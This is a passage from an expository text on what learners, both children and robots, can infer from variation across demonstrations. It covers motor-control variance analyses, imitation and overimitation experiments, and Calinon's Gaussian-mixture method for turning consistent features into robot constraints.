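| Average of u₁² + u₂² | 0 | 0.83 | 1.39 |

The second rule makes the performance look much more consistent, but the scale reading is less accurate and the person works harder. On a graph of the left hand's force against the right hand's, the outcomes initially form a round cloud. The best rule narrows the cloud along the direction that changes the total force, making it almost four times as long as it is wide.

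The example also shows why a learner that measures features one at a time can miss what matters. Under the best rule, each hand's force has a moderate variance of 0.57. If the hands varied independently, the variance of the total would be 1.14. It is actually 0.15, because one hand presses harder when the other presses more lightly. A learner would have to include the total among its features to notice this.

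### When an error counts as harmless

On the scale, an error is harmless if it leaves the total unchanged. This definition doesn't work during a longer movement, because the person may still have time to recover. Todorov and Jordan therefore use the cost-to-go, which is the cost a person can expect over the rest of the movement if they act as well as possible. A departure from the average movement is redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. A hand that drifts sideways early in a reach may add almost nothing to the cost-to-go, whereas the same drift just before the target would add a lot.

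They proved that, for small departures, the best rule corrects more strongly where the cost-to-go rises more. The proof covers a wide class of systems in which noise is proportional to the command and the effort penalty is quadratic. They also solved 100 randomly generated control problems. At every moment of the simulated movements, correction was correlated with the rise in cost-to-go, and the movements varied less in directions where errors raised it more.

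Two of their simulations resemble the scale. They use the same simulated bodies and differ only in the goal. In one, two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. They always stop close together, but the meeting place varies a good deal. In the other, the midpoint between the two points has to end at zero, and the midpoint is steady while the gap varies.

When people pursue an additional aim, such as following a particular path, their expected performance on the task worsens as they give that aim more weight relative to the task. For the person who carries coffee past the vase, keeping to the 10 cm line for no reason would take effort and might make the cup less level. If people's movements were optimal, therefore, pointless consistency should disappear with practice, and a learner could treat whatever remained consistent as necessary. The experiments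 support the claim that people control what the task requires much better than they support the claim that pointless consistency disappears.

### Splitting the variance

Researchers often identify the variables people control with a method that John Scholz and Gregor Schöner published in 1999. When someone draws on a table with an arm that bends at the shoulder, elbow and wrist, three joint angles determine the two coordinates of the pen, so the arm can move through a range of postures while the pen stays still. Scholz and Schöner call this set of postures the uncontrolled manifold, because a person who cares only about the pen's position has no reason to control which of these postures the arm is in.

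The method begins with a guess about the controlled variable, such as the pen's position, and proceeds as follows:

1. Write the variable as a function of the joint angles, and find the average posture over many repetitions at the same point in the movement.
2. Calculate how much the variable changes when each angle changes slightly from that average. These rates form a matrix, the Jacobian J.
3. Find the combinations of small changes ε that leave the variable where it was, which are the solutions of Jε = 0. They are a flat approximation to the uncontrolled manifold.
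4. Split each repetition's departure from the average posture into a part that lies in these directions and a part at right angles to them.
5. Average the squared lengths of each part, and divide by its number of dimensions. With n angles and d controlled variables, there are n − d harmless dimensions and d harmful ones.

The guess passes if the variance per dimension is larger in the harmless directions than in the harmful ones. The variance is divided by the number of dimensions because there are usually more harmless directions than harmful ones, so the harmless directions would contain more total variance even if nobody controlled anything. For the bathroom scale, J is (1, 1), and in the harmless direction one hand's force rises by as much as the other's falls. Under the best rule, the harmless variance is 1.07 and the harmful variance is 0.07.

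Scholz and Schöner applied the method to standing up from a chair, a movement that involves every major joint. Nine adults aged 22 to 28 stood up quickly under three conditions: on a solid platform, in stiff ski boots that restricted their ankles, and on a padded block less than 8 cm wide. The researchers analyzed eight body angles, using the ten attempts in each condition that were closest in duration.

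The clearest result was for the body's centre of mass, which has to stay over the feet to keep the person from falling. Under all three conditions and at every stage analysed, the body angles varied much more in ways that left the centre of mass in place than in ways that moved it (p < 0.0001). The horizontal position of the head showed a weaker effect, and only after the person had left the seat. The height of the head showed the opposite effect after the person left the seat, with the body angles varying more in ways that changed it than in ways that didn't.

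The results fit what one would expect standing up to require, which gives some support for treating low spread as a sign of importance. They are less useful to a learner measuring how important something is. Scholz and Schöner expected people to control the centre of mass more tightly when balance was harder, but the split did not differ reliably between the three conditions overall (p = 0.22). With nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and standing up quickly may already require as much control as people can manage.

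### How the choice of variables affects the split

How the variance splits into harmful and harmless parts depends on which variable the researcher guesses the person is controlling. In the bathroom scale example, if the researcher guessed the left hand's force, both variances would be 0.57 and the guess would fail. The researcher couldn't tell from this result that the total force was the variable to try instead. The researcher has to think of the right variable first, just as a robot's designer has to choose the right features.

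The split also depends on how the researcher describes the body. Suppose the outcome is the bend of the elbow, and the shoulder and elbow angles vary independently, each with a variance of 1. A researcher who records these two joint angles finds that the harmless and harmful variances are both 1, so nothing suggests that the person controls the elbow. Another researcher records the angles of the upper arm and the forearm from the horizontal. The forearm's angle includes the shoulder's movement as well as the elbow's, so the harmless variance becomes 2.5 and the harmful variance 0.5. The same movements now seem to show that the person controls the bend of the elbow.

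Scholz and Schöner measured slopes from the horizontal, which simplified their equations. This choice may have enlarged the effect for the centre of mass, but it does not produce the pattern for every variable, since the same slopes gave the opposite result for the height of the head. The choice of angles can also affect what a robot finds when it looks for consistency in recorded angles. Converting everything to the same units does not solve this problem, because both descriptions of the arm are already in degrees.

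### Changing what the task requires

In the experiments on standing up, researchers could measure which variables people kept steady, but they had to assume which ones mattered. Todorov and Jordan instead set what mattered through their instructions. They had people move a hand through either 5 or 21 targets, placed so that the average path would be nearly the same in both conditions. If people plan a path and track it, the number of targets should make little difference to how variation between trials rises and falls along the path. If they correct only the errors that matter to the task, the hand's path should vary more between targets when there are only five.

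The experiment favoured the second prediction. With five targets, the spread grew between targets and shrank as the hand approached them. With 21, it was more even along the path. The average path and speed also differed slightly between the two conditions, and people took about 1.52 seconds with five targets and 1.66 seconds with 21. To check whether these differences could explain the result, Todorov and Jordan simulated two controllers that tracked the average movements people had made. The faster controller's spread was larger by about the same amount all along the path, so it did not reproduce the rise and fall seen with five targets.

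Todorov and Jordan found the same effect when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which eight people moved through sequences of six targets or traced smooth curves. They measured how uneven the spread was by subtracting the smallest variance along the middle of the path from the largest and dividing by the average. The result was 2.10 for targets and 1.43 for curves (p < 0.01). This comparison is less direct because the average paths did not match, but the experiment used eight curves and six arrangements of targets, which should average out the effects of any one shape. In simulations, making one target smaller also reduced the spread there, and they report that an experiment with targets closely matched the model's predictions.

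These experiments provide the strongest evidence in this field for treating low spread as a sign of importance, because the spread changed when the researchers changed what the task required. But the experiments show only that importance lowers spread. A learner has to infer importance from low spread, which is safe only if little else lowers the spread.

When people trace curves, spread depends on more than importance. Every point on a curve counts equally, so if spread depended only on importance, it would be about the same everywhere and the figure would be close to zero rather than 1.43. Speed is a likely reason, because fast stretches need larger motor commands, which are noisier. Similarly, when people reach quickly for a small target, their errors are larger along the direction of movement than across it, even if errors in both directions count the same. A learner that treats low spread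 as a sign of importance could therefore mistake the slow parts of a demonstration for the important ones.

More recently, Kille, Hagemann and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a machine suppresses harmless variation. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience*, people moved between two points while physically coupled to a machine. The researchers treated sideways variation as harmless in the middle of the movement and as relevant near the target, where it affects how accurately the person stops. One controller reduced the variation in the middle, another preserved it, and in a third condition people worked without help. The researchers set up the two controllers to give similar accuracy. Preserving natural variation significantly improved usability ratings and did not harm performance.

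This supports treating the harmless spread as real freedom that people notice losing, but it does not show that they want to vary their paths for the sake of variety. Kille and colleagues suggest that people predict the effects of their actions from long experience of their own movements, and that a machine holding the hand to a narrow path conflicts with those predictions. If so, people may prefer the wider spread partly because they are used to it.

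### When repetition makes movement consistent

Experiments on repetition show that a person's past movements shape later ones, even when the person has made no error to learn from. A consistent feature may therefore result from repetition, whereas it would usually be necessary if only the task's demands and muscle noise shaped movement.

In 2010 Jörn Diedrichsen and colleagues asked people to reach for a target wide enough that they could start in slightly different directions and still hit it. The minimal intervention principle predicts that people won't correct their direction, since it doesn't affect success. The researchers then guided people's hands in a direction 8 degrees away from their previous one. When people moved freely again, their reaches had shifted towards the guided direction. The researchers call this use-dependent learning, in which a movement becomes more like earlier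 ones whether or not the earlier ones were better.

A second experiment separated this from learning by correcting errors, which was acting at the same time in the opposite direction. People moved actively while a physical constraint forced their movements in a certain direction. When the researchers removed the constraint, people at first moved away from that direction, because they were still pushing as if the constraint were there. They then moved towards it, and this effect lasted longer.

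Use-dependent learning can make a few demonstrations in a row look more consistent than the person really is. In an invented example, a person repeatedly carries a cup past a vase, and each path keeps four fifths of the previous path's deviation from their long-run average and adds new random variation with a variance of 1. The long-run variance is about 2.8, but five consecutive passes would on average show a variance of only about 0.96, roughly a third as much, because neighbouring passes resemble each other. Diedrichsen and colleagues did not measure anything like this with cups, but the example suggests that five demonstrations spread over several days would be more informative than five made within five minutes.

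In an experiment published in 2011, Timothy Verstynen and Philip Sabes directly measured the spread of people's reaches. When people had recently reached for targets near a certain location, their later reaches to that location varied less, while reaches to other targets shifted towards it. This happened even though people had no errors to correct. The spread was low at the familiar location because people had reached there often, and the location was no more important than the others.

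Verstynen and Sabes explain the result as a combination of what people see and what they have come to expect. Sight is noisy, whereas the expectation changes little from one reach to the next, so relying on it makes reaches more consistent. If a reach took nine tenths of its direction from sight and one tenth from expectation, the variance due to noise in sight would fall by 19%, since 0.9² = 0.81, but a reach to a target 10 degrees away from the expected one would miss by 1 degree. This weighting resembles the formula for combined habit and preference. As long as the target stays where the person expects it, the learner sees the greater consistency but not the error.

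Aymar de Rugy, Gerald Loeb and Timothy Carroll tested in 2012 whether people give up a familiar pattern of muscle activity once it becomes wasteful. They recorded the electrical activity of the muscles that move the wrist and used it to compute, in real time, the force the muscles would produce. This let them change a muscle's effect without altering the muscle itself. When they simulated the paralysis of one muscle, people activated all the muscles more strongly, including the useless one, instead of switching to those that could still help. When the researchers made one muscle's output unusually noisy, people kept using it. Real damage to a muscle, which left sensory feedback intact, did not change the pattern either.

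De Rugy and colleagues concluded that muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal, and that the brain recalls patterns that are good enough instead of computing the best one for the situation. They use "habit" to mean a pattern that persists when circumstances change, which is different from a pattern that varies little between repetitions. People still produced the required forces, and the habit was in how they divided the work between muscles, which few robots record. The same kind of habit could mislead a learner if it affected a feature the learner can see, such as elbow angle.

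### How defenders of optimal control can reply

Verstynen and Sabes's result is compatible with optimal control. If people are unsure where a target is, and targets tend to appear in the same place, the statistically best estimate takes past locations into account. Verstynen and Sabes show that the effect has the form of such an estimate. But the result is still a problem for a learner that infers essential features from consistency. If it is optimal to be steadier at a familiar location, even perfectly optimal people will be consistent about features that are merely familiar.

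The experiments on wrist muscles are a more serious challenge. Todorov and Jordan had already replied to a similar challenge in 2002. In an earlier experiment, a distorted display made straight reaches look curved. People made about 25% of the change needed to make their reaches look straight again, although a theory with no planned path might seem to predict no change. Todorov and Jordan answered that the best response depends on what the brain infers has changed, which may differ from what the experimenter changed, especially if the change is brief and very unlikely in ordinary life. For example, people might respond as if an unfamiliar force were pushing the hand, and adjusting to such a force could alter the path.

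The same reply would apply to a muscle that works normally but has no effect on the screen. A person who has used that muscle all their life has little reason to stop using it after a short laboratory session. The reply applies less well to the damaged muscle, because that change was real, although the participants again had little time to adapt. A defender could also argue that the brain settles on patterns that work well across a lifetime of movements, and that searching for a new pattern takes effort.

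These replies are plausible, but each makes the theory harder to test. Todorov and Jordan acknowledge that it is far from clear how to interpret the distorted display. If researchers may choose the person's beliefs and costs after seeing the movement, they can explain almost any movement as optimal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could pair any reward with some planner. The experiment with 5 and 21 targets is convincing because the targets fixed what counted as an error, and the theory then predicted where the spread would increase.

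A robot watching someone carry coffee hasn't been told where the targets are and is trying to infer them from the variation in the person's movements. Both sides of the dispute over optimality agree that past movements influence present ones, so the robot would also need to know the person's movement history.

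## Experiments on children who watch repeated actions

A child who learns a task by watching an adult has the same problem as a robot, because the adult may include unnecessary steps. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* notes that a demonstrator may act inefficiently out of habit, error or inexperience. Researchers can study how children handle this by showing them an unfamiliar toy and secretly controlling when it works.

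Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, asked whether children who watch a task several times leave out steps that appear in only some of the demonstrations, such as wiping one's hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. The feature here is whether a step occurs, rather than a measurement such as tilt.

### A toy that plays music

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested this with 81 children aged roughly three and a half to nearly six. An adult showed each child a toy, said it played music but she did not know how to make it go, and tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. She performed each sequence twice. The researchers operated the music remotely and assigned each child to one of three conditions.

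The letters in the table stand for actions. The last four columns show how many children did each thing on their turn.

| Condition | Music followed | No music followed | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only BC | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC, ABC, ABC | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

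If the children had copied only the actions that all the successful sequences had in common, they would have done ABC in the first condition, BC in the second and C in the third. Their choices shifted in that direction. Seven children in the BC condition did B and then C, although nobody had shown them those two actions alone. The adult's actions were identical in the BC and C conditions, so the children must have attended to which sequences produced music as well as to which actions she repeated. But even in the BC condition, more children copied a whole sequence than shortened it, so variation only partly determined what they copied.

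In the ABC condition, A and B always occurred together, so the demonstrations could not show whether A was needed. This gap is much like the one in the coffee example, where the vase never moved. Most children still included A.

### How the model weighs the evidence

Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the children with a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation and updates it with new evidence. The model treats each sequence the adult performs, and any shorter sequence at the end of it, as a possible cause of the music. After ABC, for example, the possible causes are ABC, BC and C. Each explanation is a set of these causes, any one of which always makes the toy play.

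Before any demonstrations, a sequence of n actions has this probability of being among the causes:

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−b(n − 2))).

A low p represents a belief that few sequences work, and a positive b represents a belief that adults rarely perform useless actions, which makes longer sequences more likely causes. The values p = 0.1 and b = 1.4 fitted the children best. With these values, a three-action sequence has a starting probability of 31%, a two-action sequence 10%, and a single action 3%.

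In the BC condition, the demonstrations fit two kinds of explanation. BC may be enough, or ABC, DBC and EBC may all work separately. The second explanation is less probable because it needs three causes instead of one, but the model also assigns higher probability to long causes, so the two considerations roughly cancel. The model predicts that a child will do BC alone 49% of the time in the BC condition and 22% of the time in the ABC condition. Of the children who did either BC or a whole successful sequence, 41% did BC in the BC condition and 5% in the ABC condition.

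Across all three conditions, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.93. This is a weak test of the model because the researchers had chosen p and b to fit these choices. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that, because each child gave only one response, the results can't show whether individual children weigh probabilities or only the group behaves as if they do.

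In the model, a learner can also gain a lot from a failure. If ABC and DBC both produce music, BC is the most likely choice, but its probability is only 34%. If ABC produces music and DBC does not, neither BC nor C can be a cause, and ABC is the certain choice. A robot that learns only from successful demonstrations never sees such failures.

The certainty depends on the assumption that causes always work. *Judicious imitation* (Hooppell, 2007; research also published by Schulz, Hooppell and Jenkins, 2008) investigated whether children assume this too. Toddlers and preschoolers copied an action more faithfully when it always produced its effect than when it only sometimes did, even when the researchers matched how often the effect occurred. A further study suggested that preschoolers care whether an action reliably achieves a goal, as well as whether the adult achieves it. Hooppell suggests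 that varying an unreliable action could help children discover what really causes the effect.

### When the adult is a teacher

In a second experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues showed 27 other children the same actions and outcomes as in the BC condition, but the adult said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. Fourteen children copied a whole successful sequence, 13 did something else, and none did BC alone. Seven children had done BC alone when the adult claimed not to know how the toy worked.

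The number of complete copies rose only from 10 to 14, so the clearest change was that the shortened version disappeared. The comparison also uses children from two separate experiments. But the model had predicted a shift towards whole sequences with p and b unchanged.

A smaller example shows why a teacher makes a difference. Suppose an adult does action A and then action B, and a sticker comes out of a box. The child at first thinks it equally likely that B alone is enough and that the box requires both actions.

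- An adult who acts at random is just as likely to do A and B in either case, so the demonstration tells the child nothing about A.
- An adult who knows how to get the sticker will do both actions if the box requires both. If B is enough, the adult might do B alone or A and B, say with equal probability. The odds that the box requires both are now 2 to 1.
- A teacher chooses what to show by how well it would convince the child of the truth. If B is enough, showing B alone would prove it, while showing both would leave the child at 50%. A teacher who chose in proportion to these figures would show both only a third of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1. They rise further if the child assumes that the teacher expects this reasoning.

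Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children learn the intended material quickly but limits the hypotheses they consider. If a teacher includes an unnecessary step out of habit, a child who trusts the teacher will be more confident that the step is necessary than a child who happened to watch someone experimenting.

Younger children may not reason like this. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, tested 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months with a box that dispensed stickers. An adult performed two actions, but only the second was necessary. Depending on the condition, she read a clipboard and ignored the box, watched the box but ignored the child, or made eye contact and called the child by name. She performed the first action either on the same box as the second or on a separate one.

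The toddlers were less likely to copy the first action when it took place on the separate box, but the adult's behaviour made no significant difference (p = 0.30). They copied the first action in 12% of the attempts that released a sticker, compared with 67% for three- to five-year-olds on the same task. A possible reason is that they expected one action to be enough, since Tecwyn and colleagues' model fitted them best when it gave a 93% prior probability to causes with a single action. Children with that expectation might ignore the first action whoever performs it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether they understand teaching.

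*Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, 2025 preprint) compared 39 three- to five-year-olds with 21 capuchin monkeys. The physical plausibility of an action and the demonstrator's communicative cues affected copying in both species. Comparison with Bayesian models suggests that only the children may have understood the cues as a sign that somebody was teaching them.

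These studies imply that a robot needs to know why a person is performing a task before it can interpret the variation. Someone who agrees to demonstrate for a robot is presumably trying to teach it, but may not know which demonstrations would be most informative.

### Understanding an action from its circumstances

A learner who sees only one demonstration has no variation to use, but the circumstances may explain the action. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether infants take those circumstances into account. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while her hands held a blanket around her. When the infants had a turn a week later, 69% of those who had seen free hands touched the lamp with their heads, compared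 with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants copy an unusual method only if it seems the most rational one available. An adult who used her head instead of her free hands must have had a reason. If her hands were occupied, she had to use her head, so an infant whose hands are free can ignore the method.

Later studies have cast doubt on this explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, propose that something eye-catching, such as the blanket, may distract infants from the head movement. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in the two conditions, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that 46% of infants copied the head touch from memory, while only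 2 of 41 infants who had not seen it performed it. Infants did not copy it more often when the adult's hands were visible.

It therefore remains uncertain whether infants reason about what the adult could have done. The reasoning is sound either way, and a robot could use it if it had a record of the demonstrator's constraints. For example, if someone carries coffee with their left hand in every demonstration because their right hand is in a cast, they have not shown that the left hand matters.

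### When children copy steps that plainly do nothing

In an experiment published in 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had an adult push a stick into the top of a puzzle box, which achieved nothing, and then use it to get a reward out through the front. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees could see that the first step did nothing and left it out. Three- and four-year-old children usually copied both steps.

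In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) introduced the term overimitation for copying unnecessary steps in this way. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have since found it in adults and in several cultures, but not in other primates. In most of these experiments, the children saw the same steps in every demonstration, including the unnecessary ones.

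Lyons argues that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, they tend to assume, sometimes mistakenly, that the action helps to make the object work. This assumption would often be useful with tools whose mechanism is hidden. In 2011 Lyons and colleagues told four- and five-year-olds that they were racing a puppet to get a toy out of a box. The children could win only by skipping the unnecessary steps, but they still tended to copy them, as one would expect if they thought the steps were necessary. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* also supports an explanation based on causal beliefs, since children copied a useless action more when the adult used the same tool for the useful one.

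Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) first showed preschoolers a video of someone opening a puzzle box in two steps, which the children copied. The researchers then showed them a video with four steps, two of them irrelevant, and let them try the same box again. This time the children added the irrelevant steps, and older children did so more than younger ones. The children had good evidence that two steps were enough, and a learner that looked for what the two demonstrations had in common would have left the other steps out.

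A second explanation is that children trust the adult to show them only what matters. Buchsbaum and colleagues' model of teaching includes this inference, which could explain why preschoolers copy more than toddlers. But children also overimitate when nobody is teaching them. Nielsen, Moore and Mohamedally found in 2012 that children who watched an adult teach someone else copied the irrelevant steps as much as the children being taught. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* also describes mixed evidence. In one study, infants copied the head touch more often after an adult had communicated with them, while in another, five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult had.

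A third explanation is that children see the steps as the conventional way to do the task. Over (2013) argues that we can't understand why children copy selectively in some cases and faithfully in others without considering the social side of imitation. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point to goals at several levels. A child may want both to get the toy out and to do it the way the adult did. That child could copy a useless step without having a mistaken belief about the box.

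Ben Kenward reported in 2012 that three- to five-year-olds objected when another player left out an unnecessary action, and sometimes showed the player the "right" way. A demonstrator's group can also matter more to children than the demonstrator's success. In *Group conquers efficacy* (2019), when both demonstrators belonged to the child's own group, 87.5% of six-year-olds copied the one who always succeeded over the one who succeeded less often. When only the less successful demonstrator belonged to the child's group, 75% copied that person. Four-year-olds also preferred the more successful demonstrator when group membership was equal, but showed no clear preference when only the less successful one belonged to their group.

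Evans (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed an irrelevant action in front of four- to six-year-olds. The children did not simply copy the action when most demonstrators performed it. This seems to conflict with Speidel and colleagues' result, since the children in both experiments had seen people succeed with and without the extra steps. The results may differ because the children in Speidel and colleagues' experiment had just watched the longer version when they took their turn, whereas those in Evans's could compare several people who acted differently.

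A child may copy the same step for more than one of these three reasons. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied helpful and unhelpful models equally until they realised the task had more than one solution, and then preferred the helpful ones. Seeing variation may therefore lead a child to choose whom to copy, rather than to drop the steps that vary.

### Actions that matter without causing anything

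Clinking glasses before drinking doesn't change how the drink tastes, but someone at the table might mind if a guest left it out. A step can therefore matter to people without being necessary for the physical outcome. These are two of the senses of "essential" distinguished earlier.

Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that when children see people repeat a sequence with no obvious physical effect, they may suspect that it has a social or psychological purpose. They had not tested this, but research on adults suggests something similar. According to *The role of context in “overimitation”*, Schachner and Carey found in 2013 that adults who saw someone jump up and down and from side to side, with no objects nearby, tended to conclude that the movements themselves were the goal, as in dancing. People also draw this conclusion when an action is deliberate but clearly an inefficient way to reach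 a known goal.

A learner that tested only which steps affect the outcome would classify the clink as incidental. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) describes how copying everything lets a child quickly learn conventions and rituals that would be difficult to work out alone.

The disadvantage of copying everything is that the child also picks up habits. If someone always taps the lid of a jar before opening it, the child will copy the tap whether it is a treasured family ritual or only a habit. A robot that keeps only causally necessary steps will leave out the tap in either case.

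The children in Kenward's experiment judged it wrong to leave out the action. Their protests show what they thought people should do, but not whether the adult who demonstrated the action cared about it.

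## Robots that turn consistent features into constraints

The children in these experiments only had to decide which actions to copy, but a robot arm also needs a position for every joint at every moment and a rule for how strictly to keep to it. Calinon and colleagues, whose robot learned to move a chess queen, get both from the demonstrations. The robot follows the average path, and keeps to it more strictly where the demonstrations vary less.

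### From recordings to a weighted path

The demonstrator stood behind a small humanoid robot whose motors offered no resistance, and moved both its arms through the task by hand. The robot recorded nine joint angles, the positions of its two hands, the position of each hand relative to the object, and whether each hand was open. Recording through the robot's own joints avoids translating a human's movements into a robot's. The researchers rescaled every recording to 100 time steps.

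The method next simplifies the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the recordings vary most, and keeps the fewest directions that cover 98% of the variance. In one task this reduced nine joint angles to five numbers and six hand coordinates to four. The robot rebuilds its movements from the average plus the directions it kept, so it holds each discarded direction at its average value. This creates some of the strictest constraints before the method has calculated any weights. For example, if every demonstration moves an object within one plane, the robot can't deal with an object that starts outside that plane.

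People also perform the same movement at different speeds. A hand that moves at 10 cm per second but starts half a second late stays 5 cm behind, although it follows the same path. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the recordings to line up their matching parts, so that differences in timing aren't mistaken for differences in position.

The method then fits several Gaussian distributions to the aligned recordings, with time as one of the dimensions. Each distribution covers a stretch of the movement. For a single coordinate x, it gives the following at time t:

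expected position = μ_x + (σ_xt/σ_t²)(t − μ_t)

remaining variance = σ_x² − σ_xt²/σ_t²

Here μ_x and μ_t are the averages of position and time within the stretch, σ_x² and σ_t² are their variances, and σ_xt is their covariance, which measures how position changes with time. If σ_x² is 4.5, σ_t² is 0.25 and σ_xt is 1, the remaining variance is 4.5 − 1/0.25 = 0.5. Most of the original variance came from the hand's movement, and only 0.5 reflects disagreement between the demonstrations.

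Gaussian mixture regression blends these straight stretches into one smooth path with a covariance at every moment. The 2007 formula makes the covariance too small at the joins because it multiplies each distribution's covariance by the square of its share. Where two equally wide distributions have equal shares, the result is half as large as either, so the robot would be twice as strict there for no reason in the demonstrations. *Learning from demonstration with model-based Gaussian process* (Jaquier, Ginsbourger and Calinon, 2019) avoids this by using the standard formula for the variance of a mixture.

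Finally, the method turns the covariance into a penalty. If d is the difference between a candidate position and the average path, the penalty is dᵀWd, where the weight matrix W is the inverse of the covariance. For a single feature, W is the precision. In the coffee example, the penalty would be 2 for a tilt one degree from the average and 0.08 for a height one centimetre from the average. This is the quadratic penalty that follows from noisy rationality when every feature has the same attention parameter, so the robot treats a feature that demonstrators neglected as one they didn't care about.

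A full matrix can also represent coordination between features. When two hands press on a bathroom scale, each hand's force varies moderately, but W would penalise a departure that changes the total force about 14 times as heavily as an equally large one that leaves the total unchanged. The researcher no longer has to think of the total in advance, provided it is a simple sum of the recorded features.

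The robot adds up the penalties for its joint angles, its hand positions and its hands' positions relative to the object, and chooses the movement with the lowest total. It can't choose these three independently, because its joint angles determine where its hands are, and moving the object changes the hands' positions relative to it. Since the total penalty is quadratic, the robot can calculate the best movement at each time step without trial and error.

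### Chess, a bucket and sugar

Calinon and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. An expert user demonstrated the chess and bucket tasks seven times each, and the sugar task four times with each hand. In the bucket task, the robot grasps a bucket with both hands and puts it in a particular place. In the sugar task, the robot takes a piece of sugar from a box and brings it to its mouth.

The bucket task showed a constraint most clearly. Between time steps 30 and 50, while the robot was grasping and holding the bucket, the band around the average position of its hands relative to the bucket was narrow in every direction. At the end of the movement, the band around the hands' average position in the room was narrow instead, because the demonstrator always put the bucket in the same place. Nobody had told the robot that its hands' position relative to the bucket mattered in the first part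 of the task and the destination mattered in the last.

The researchers then moved the objects to new positions. When the changes were small, the robot adapted its movements and reproduced the main features of each task. In the sugar task, it calculated the cost of using each arm and chose the arm with the lower cost. The boundary between the two choices ran along the robot's midline, a sensible division that nobody had programmed.

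These experiments show that the method can work, but the paper gives no success rates, so we can't tell how reliable it is. Without a comparison against a robot that weighted every feature equally, we also can't tell how much the weights helped. The expert also tried to explore the variation each task allowed, which teachers who repeat themselves would not do. Even so, the bucket always ended in the same place, so the robot couldn't learn whether the destination mattered.

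### Consistent relative to what?

A reference frame is the object or place from which a learner measures positions, and the choice of frame affects which features look consistent. Suppose the vase in the coffee example stands 30 cm from the table's edge and the cup passes between them. The cup was 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 cm from the edge, so it was 20, 19, 20, 21 and 20 cm from the vase. Both sets of distances have a variance of 0.5, so the path is as consistent relative to the vase as it is relative to the table, as long as the vase stays where it is.

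A learner that uses both frames would give each a precision of 2. If somebody then moved the vase to 34 cm, the table's frame would give a path at 10 cm and the vase's frame a path at 14 cm, so the robot would pass at 12 cm. Someone who followed the line from habit would pass at 10 cm, and someone who cared only about the gap would pass at 14 cm. The robot matches neither because the learner has counted the same five recordings twice. Double counting also raises the combined precision to 4, so the robot keeps to its 12 cm line twice as strictly as the person in the recordings kept to theirs.

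Moving the vase between demonstrations would have prevented this. The table shows what two people might do.

| Position of the vase (cm from edge) | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who follows the line: cup to edge | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Person who follows the line: cup to vase | 16 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 12.5 |
| Person who keeps the gap: cup to edge | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 8.5 |
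| Person who keeps the gap: cup to vase | 20 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 0.5 |

With the vase at 34 cm, the robot would pass at 10.2 cm if it had learned from the first person and at 13.8 cm if from the second. The robot can infer from the demonstrations which frame to use, but not why the person used it, because a habitual movement can also follow the vase's position.

The robot's compromise can also differ from a person's. When habit supplies three quarters of the precision and preference supplies the rest, the person's path moves a quarter as far as the vase. Over the same five vase positions, the path's expected variance is about 1.1 relative to the edge and 6.1 relative to the vase. With the vase at 34 cm, the robot would pass at 10.6 cm and the person at 11 cm.

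The relevant frame may change during a task. Calinon and colleagues give the example of picking up a ball from a different place each time and dropping it into a fixed basket. The hand has to be in the right place relative to the ball when picking it up, and relative to the room when dropping it.

In *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints*, Calinon and Billard tested such changes with two robot arms and five demonstrations of each task. In the first task, an arm took a glass from a shelf and put it on a coaster, and the researchers moved both objects between demonstrations. The robot's movement depended mainly on the position of the glass at first, and this dependence shifted smoothly to the position of the coaster. In the second task, an arm picked up a glass and emptied it into a basin. Control shifted from the position of the glass to the arm's joint angles, which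 tilted the glass.

The second result is harder to interpret because the basin never moved. Always emptying the glass in the same place makes the arm's posture consistent, even if the task only requires the liquid to land in the basin. If somebody moved the basin, a robot that repeated the same joint angles could pour the liquid on the table. The researchers had resolved this ambiguity for the glass by varying its position, but not for the basin.

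### Models with several reference frames

Calinon describes a more general method in *Robot Learning with Task-Parameterized Generative Models*. The task parameters are facts about the current situation, usually the positions and orientations of objects. The experimenter supplies a list of reference frames that might matter, and the learner represents every demonstration in each frame. It then fits one mixture model in which every component has a separate mean and covariance for each frame.

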